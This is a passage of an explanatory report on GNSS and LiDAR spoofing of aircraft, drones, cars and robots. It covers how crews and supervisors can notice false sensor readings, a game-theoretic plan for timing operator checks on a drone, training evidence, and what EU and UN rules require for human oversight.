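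No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. EASA considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may take longer to notice it. JASPER, a European system still in development, should recognise suspicious signals and show pilots a warning, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026).

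A vague warning can do harm as well as good. In the experiment by Gontar and colleagues, the attack was a false reading from a radio beacon on the ground. The air traffic controller who gave the vague warning also banned further radio calls, so the pilots could not ask what was wrong. Of the 10 pilots who experienced the attack, 7 turned at the right place with the warning and 4 without it. Of the 11 who were not under attack, 8 turned at the right place with the warning and all 11 without it. The total was 15 of 21 both with and without the warning.

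These differences are too small to rule out chance. If they are real, the warning raised the success rate by 30 percentage points when it was true and lowered it by 27 when it was false. It would then do more good than harm only if at least about half of all such warnings were true. Few detectors could achieve that where attacks are rare. A message that named the suspect instrument and a working alternative might do less harm when false, but the experiment did not include one.

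A display can also show how uncertain a reading is. Airliners broadcast a score from 0 to 11 for the quality of their position. According to EASA (2026), 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of the reported position, and 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). The agency uses these scores to look for jamming, but they are less useful against spoofing, because a receiver estimates its own accuracy largely from how consistent the signals are with each other, and good counterfeit signals are consistent too. A label such as "accurate to 3 metres" could therefore make a false position more convincing.

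Comparing two sources can reveal an error that neither shows alone. EASA lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed as a common symptom of spoofing. Suppose an airliner's instruments show an airspeed of 450 knots and a GPS ground speed of 330 knots. Each figure is possible, but together they imply a headwind of 120 knots. If the forecast was for 20 knots, one of the figures is probably wrong. If a display showed the calculated wind beside the forecast, the pilot wouldn't have to do the arithmetic.

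Designers also have to decide which warnings take priority. The EASA bulletin reports that some crews have responded to false terrain warnings by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a false terrain warning could suppress a real alert about another aircraft.

The survey drone's screen could show an aerial photograph of the reported position beside the live camera picture. The photograph would have to come from an archive, because the drone may tag its own pictures with the false position. One wheat field would look much like another, so the drone should prompt its operator to compare the pictures over places that are easy to tell apart.

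### Choosing when to ask the operator

Elfar and colleagues worked out how software could choose those places. They treat a flight as a game in which the drone and its operator play against an attacker who falsifies the satellite position. The drone moves across a 10-by-10 grid, one square at a time, in any of eight directions. The attacker can turn each move by at most one direction, for example from north to north-east, because the researchers assume other defences would detect a larger change. Six intended moves north could still leave the drone six squares too far east.

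At chosen moments, the drone asks the operator whether the camera picture matches the reported position. The chance of a correct answer depends on how similar the two places look. If *s* is the probability that a person would judge two views to be the same place, then

*P*(correct) = *s* if the places are the same, and 1 − *s* if they are different

An operator with a 30% chance of confusing two villages therefore has a 70% chance of noticing that the drone is over the wrong one. To estimate *s*, the researchers asked people to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places on a scale from 1 to 5. They then trained a program to predict the ratings from terrain, roads and landmarks.

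The drone has to plan without information about the attacker's actions. The researchers use a "delayed-action game", which fixes a series of drone moves before calculating the attacker's responses, so the plan cannot rely on information that a real drone would not have. A program then searches for the route and the time of the next check that give the best chance of avoiding known hazards, reaching a checkpoint and getting a correct answer, whatever the attacker does.

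In the example, the guaranteed chance of a correct answer fell as the drone waited longer to ask, probably because a longer wait lets the attacker steer the drone to more places, including one that looks like the expected view. But asking too often adds to the operator's work. Asking after six moves was a good compromise on the first leg, because it required less of a detour than nearby options and was about as reliable as asking after seven or eight.

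With four or fewer checks, the plan could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack. This result depends on the map and an unusually capable attacker, so it does not mean that every drone flight needs five checks. The model also excludes attacks during at least the first leg and does not account for the operator's skill or workload. It assumes that repeating a check does not change the chance of success, although an operator who has confused two villages once may well do so again.

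The time needed to build the model rises steeply as the plan looks further ahead, from under 3 seconds for a three-move leg to about 92 minutes for an eight-move one. An operator could prepare such a plan before a flight, but a drone could not easily recalculate it after a change of route. Elfar and colleagues tested the plans by calculation and with sets of pictures, but did not have operators follow one through a complete flight.

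### What the machine does while the person decides

A machine that has asked for help is usually still moving. If a person needs a time *T* to decide, and the machine travels at speed *v* and brakes at a rate *a*, it will stop within a clear distance *D* only if

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*

Suppose a delivery robot has 10 metres of clear pavement ahead and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If its supervisor needs 5 seconds to decide, the robot can safely travel at up to 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk. If the supervisor is watching several robots and needs 20 seconds, the limit falls to 0.5 metres per second. Slowing down therefore gives the supervisor time to think, provided that the sensor measuring the 10 metres is not the one in doubt.

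Holding position may be no safer, because a drone needs a position sensor to hover in one place. The drone at White Sands was trying to hold its position when false GPS signals made it descend. Returning home automatically has the same weakness if the drone navigates by satellite. If the receiver's readings may be wrong, the drone could instead use a camera to stay above the same patch of ground. It could also use an altimeter to climb away from obstacles, provided its height estimate no longer relies on GPS.

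A car that stops relying on its LiDAR may be able to continue on cameras and radar, but it should drive more slowly because it can no longer measure distances as well. If the sensors disagree about whether a pedestrian is present and the car cannot determine which is wrong, it is usually safer to assume the pedestrian is there. However, someone could then stop the car by making one sensor detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

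Stopping can be dangerous. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a humanoid that cuts the power to its joints may fall on someone. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, the car first issues a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before doing this, unless there is a severe failure. But if false LiDAR data convincingly show an empty road, they will not trigger the request.

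Helicopter crews have more options than aeroplane crews because they can slow down. EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) advises helicopter crews to treat every integrity warning as real, adjust their speed and path as necessary, and switch to backup instruments or navigate by sight. Where false alarms are common, crews can more easily keep following this advice if their first response is minor, such as slowing down, rather than abandoning the flight.

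### Advice and training in aviation

Aviation has more experience with false navigation signals than any other civilian field. The EASA bulletin tells airlines to train crews regularly to recognise jamming and spoofing. Crews who suspect spoofing should compare their position with radio beacons, compare satellite time with another clock, listen closely to air traffic control, and follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. The bulletin also gives pilots and controllers standard phrases for reporting interference.

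Some of the advice is about not depending on satellite navigation alone. Before flying into an affected area, airlines should check that their backups to satellite navigation work. If another system is out of service, its replacement should not depend on satellites. Both recommendations make an exception for one flight to a place where engineers can make repairs. Controllers should be ready to direct aircraft where they have radar or another independent means of tracking them.

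EASA also suggests that airlines consider cockpit tablet applications that show areas of interference. According to Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA, crews may not know at first whether a fault is in their own aircraft or affects the wider airspace. The applications could help them tell. But EASA warns in its bulletin that the tablets can themselves show a false aircraft position, so a crew might see their aircraft outside an area of interference that it had already entered.

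In March 2026, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, revised its guide for pilots on satellite navigation (GNSS) interference. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the guide describes the signs of interference and recommends cross-checks against other sources. The guide also covers training, according to NBAA (2026), a business aviation association that contributed to the revision.

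RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) lists fatigue, mistrust of cockpit systems and slow or inaccurate responses to alerts among the effects of GNSS interference on pilots. Training pilots to doubt their instruments could add to the mistrust, so they also have to learn which instruments remain reliable.

The EASA bulletin states that its recommendations are not mandatory. The FAA guide is neither formal policy nor regulation, according to Beauchamp's *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*, written for the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier.

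The best evidence that preparation helps comes from a ship simulator study. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 qualified seafarers steered a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait while researchers falsified its satellite position. Those who had been briefed on cyber-attacks performed better overall and had a higher proportion of safe passages than those given a routine briefing. They also reported more suspicion and relied less on the main electronic display, which suggests that they did better because they cross-checked more.

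The ship study had a control group, so it is stronger evidence than the improvement among Swedish air traffic controllers, who might have benefited only from practice. But each crew member made a single run, so the study does not show whether a briefing still helps months later, after hundreds of voyages on which nothing went wrong.

The flight simulator study by Durieux and colleagues weakly supports teaching pilots to look beyond the main flight data. Students who gave more of their attention to that data tended to take longer to notice a problem, but the correlation was only 0.189. The researchers recommend training in spoofing and in navigation systems that do not use GPS, but they did not test such training.

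EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, credits short-term measures such as raising pilot awareness with containing the threat from GNSS interference so far, but adds that more needs to be done (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). This is plausible, though nobody can observe how the same flights would have gone without the advice. The joint action plan followed a request for immediate action from 13 EU countries in June 2025, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

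Incident reports could provide better evidence. EASA now lets airlines skip reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because such reports add little to what aircraft broadcasts already show, but it still wants every spoofing event reported. If the reports also recorded what first made the crew suspicious, they could show which cues work outside a simulator.

### What the rules require

Laws can require manufacturers to support oversight, but the existence of such laws does not show that overseers notice more attacks. The table shows whether the main rules for robots and vehicles cover false physical signals and whether they require an independent check for the overseer.

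| Rule | Who it applies to | False physical signals | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Wording broad enough, but does not name them | Not required |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including mobile robots, from January 2027 | Wording broad enough, but does not name them | Not required, but supervisors need an accurate view |
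| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers of road vehicles, already in force | Names some examples | Not required |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, as a voluntary standard | Treats cybersecurity as far as it affects safety | Not required |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. As adopted in 2024, the article requires designers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The "safe state" requirement matters for robots because an immediate stop may not be safe.

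The article requires oversight measures that fit the risk and the circumstances, but it does not explicitly require an independent check on the sensors. One could argue that it implies one, because an overseer cannot watch for anomalies if every reading on the screen comes from the sensor under attack. It does require a separate check for one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both people may be looking at the same image, so this rule does not guarantee an independent source.

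Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make an AI model err. This isn't limited to attacks over computer networks, so it could plausibly cover a false laser pulse. The article also mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, but doesn't require that an overseer be able to read them.

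*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 mostly does not apply to cars and drones, because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle and aviation laws.

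The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to be protected from corruption through connected devices, which is mainly a digital threat. It also requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and this could cover light, sound or radio waves. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must receive information that gives a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's movement and surroundings. A robot that sends its supervisor a false position does not provide such a view, but the regulation leaves the manufacturer to decide how to prevent this.

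UN Regulation 155 is the most explicit about physical signals. It requires vehicle manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the EU has applied it to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. Its list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages and using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings. Manufacturers must reduce such risks in the vehicle, but the regulation does not require them to give a driver or remote supervisor a second source of information.

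Robot standards grew out of accident prevention. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity where it affects safety. IEC 61496, which covers the optical sensors that stop a machine when someone comes too close, requires manufacturers to test them against interfering light, including light from another sensor of the same design. These tests cover an accidental form of LiDAR interference, but an attacker can time false pulses in ways that a neighbouring sensor would not.

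Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can. A regulator could test this for sensor attacks by feeding a robot false readings while its usual supervisor watches the usual screen, and measuring how often the supervisor notices in time.
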